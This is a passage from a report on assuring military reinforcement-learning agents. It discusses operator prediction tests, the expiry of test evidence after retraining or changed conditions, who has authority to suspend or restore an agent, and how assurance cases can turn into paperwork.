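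What to change depends on the pattern of errors. If one operator is wrong where others are right, more training may help that operator. If several experienced operators confidently make the same dangerous mistake, the developers should examine the display and the agent. Until they fix the problem, the commander should remove those situations from the envelope or add a runtime constraint. If the agent's unexpected action turns out to be a good one, the staff can add it to the training instead of suppressing it. After any change, the operators need new test situations, because they may remember the old ones.

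Developers could also choose a more predictable agent that performs slightly worse. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) is an Australian study of a proposed system that would let one operator manage several uncrewed vehicles. It suggests that a less efficient algorithm may sometimes serve a decision-maker better if it is more consistent with how people ought to decide, but it did not examine RL or measure the trade-off. A prediction test would measure how much better operators understand the more predictable agent, and rollouts would measure how much performance the commander gives up.

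An operator can pass this test even if the agent behaves badly, because bad behaviour may be predictable. The test therefore supports only the claim that operators know what to expect. It is more demanding than the experiments on explanations in which participants predicted an agent's next move, because it also covers what the operator would do with the prediction.

### Retraining and the expiry of evidence

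Test results can lose their value even if nobody changes the agent. The river-crossing case should therefore state which events would invalidate each piece of evidence.

| Event | Evidence that expires | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A flood changes the river bed | The comparison between simulator and ford | Engineers measure the ford again before anyone uses the agent there |
| The enemy introduces a new weapon | Rollouts and adversarial tests without it | Testers add it to the simulator and repeat them |
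| The enemy may have captured the agent | Adversarial tests that assumed a less informed attacker | A team attacks the agent with full access to the policy |
| New operators arrive | The prediction test, for those operators | They take it before using the agent |
| Developers retrain the agent | All evidence about its behaviour | Testers repeat the case with new scenarios |
| A year passes | Anything nobody has renewed | Approval ends unless someone renews it |

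Retraining has the widest effect because improving one behaviour can damage another. If developers teach the agent to avoid the orchards, it may start losing fights at the ford that it used to win. Old tests are useful for finding such damage, but passing them again is weak evidence once developers have used them to guide retraining, so the case needs new scenarios for the final test.

Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from other industries. In aviation and nuclear power, a change in how a system behaves can trigger a new approval even if nobody has declared a change to its design. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration has guidance on plans that authorise a limited range of changes to a medical device in advance. A similar plan for the river agent might let engineers update its map, but not change the penalty for a lost unit, without repeating every test.

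When agents get a new policy for each mission, as AGAMOTTO's do, testers would have to assess the training procedure instead. They could train 60 agents on missions drawn at random from the envelope and test each one thoroughly. If all 60 pass, the upper bound on the share of missions that produce a faulty agent is about 5 per cent. At six hours an agent, this would take one computer 15 days. Each new policy would still need a short check before use, and testers would have to start again after any change to the simulator or the reward.

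Someone also has to have the power to withdraw approval. According to Richard and colleagues, the decision to field a system usually rests with an authority outside the test organisation, which weighs the results against operational need, cost and schedule. That authority may be far from the river when the agent starts to behave oddly. A workable division would let more people stop the agent than restart it:

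- the operator can stop using it immediately for the current mission;
- the commander can suspend it throughout the force;
- the head of testing can declare that evidence has expired, which suspends the agent automatically;
- only the authority that approved the agent can restore it, after seeing new evidence.

The developer can recommend any of these steps, but should not be able to lift a suspension.

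The hardest part is deciding how much change should suspend the agent. If every small deviation does, the staff will lose the agent when they need it and may start ignoring the alarms. If the threshold is too high, they may discover the change only after a failed crossing. Richard and colleagues regard this as a main unresolved research question, so the thresholds in any current scheme rest partly on judgement.

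### Can assurance become paperwork?

An assurance case can give false confidence. A supplier that wants a contract has reason to start from the conclusion it wants and collect evidence to fit. An official with a deadline may check that each document exists without reading it. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that preparing its safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise, because those involved assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway.

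The AMLAS-RL paper shows that errors can easily get through even when the people involved take assurance seriously. The printed reward formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so it would give the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The printed conditions for the mathematical model also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. These errors are probably in the paper and not the software, since the trained vehicle seldom hit anything. But an official who checked only that the file contained a reward function and a formal model would have approved both.

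Richard and colleagues make a related criticism of testing agents built on language models, where results may satisfy the process without justifying the inference from tests to field use. Abandoning assurance cases would not solve this, because commanders would still decide whether to use agents, but without writing down their reasons. The river-crossing case at least shows that the whole argument depends on the simulator, so an engineer who has driven through the ford can object.

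A case is more likely to influence decisions if someone outside the project sets the pass marks before testing, and if an independent team gets time and credit for trying to find flaws in the argument. This takes skilled people away from other work, and a small headquarters may not have them. A headquarters without them could make a narrower claim that needs less evidence, such as that the agent is used only to suggest crossings that the staff also plan themselves.

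An inspector can also look at what earlier cases changed. In the AMLAS-RL example, the targeted trials led to more work on the vehicle. If a headquarters has approved 30 agents without ever narrowing an envelope, delaying a deployment or withdrawing approval, the inspector should try to reproduce the most important result in one of its cases.
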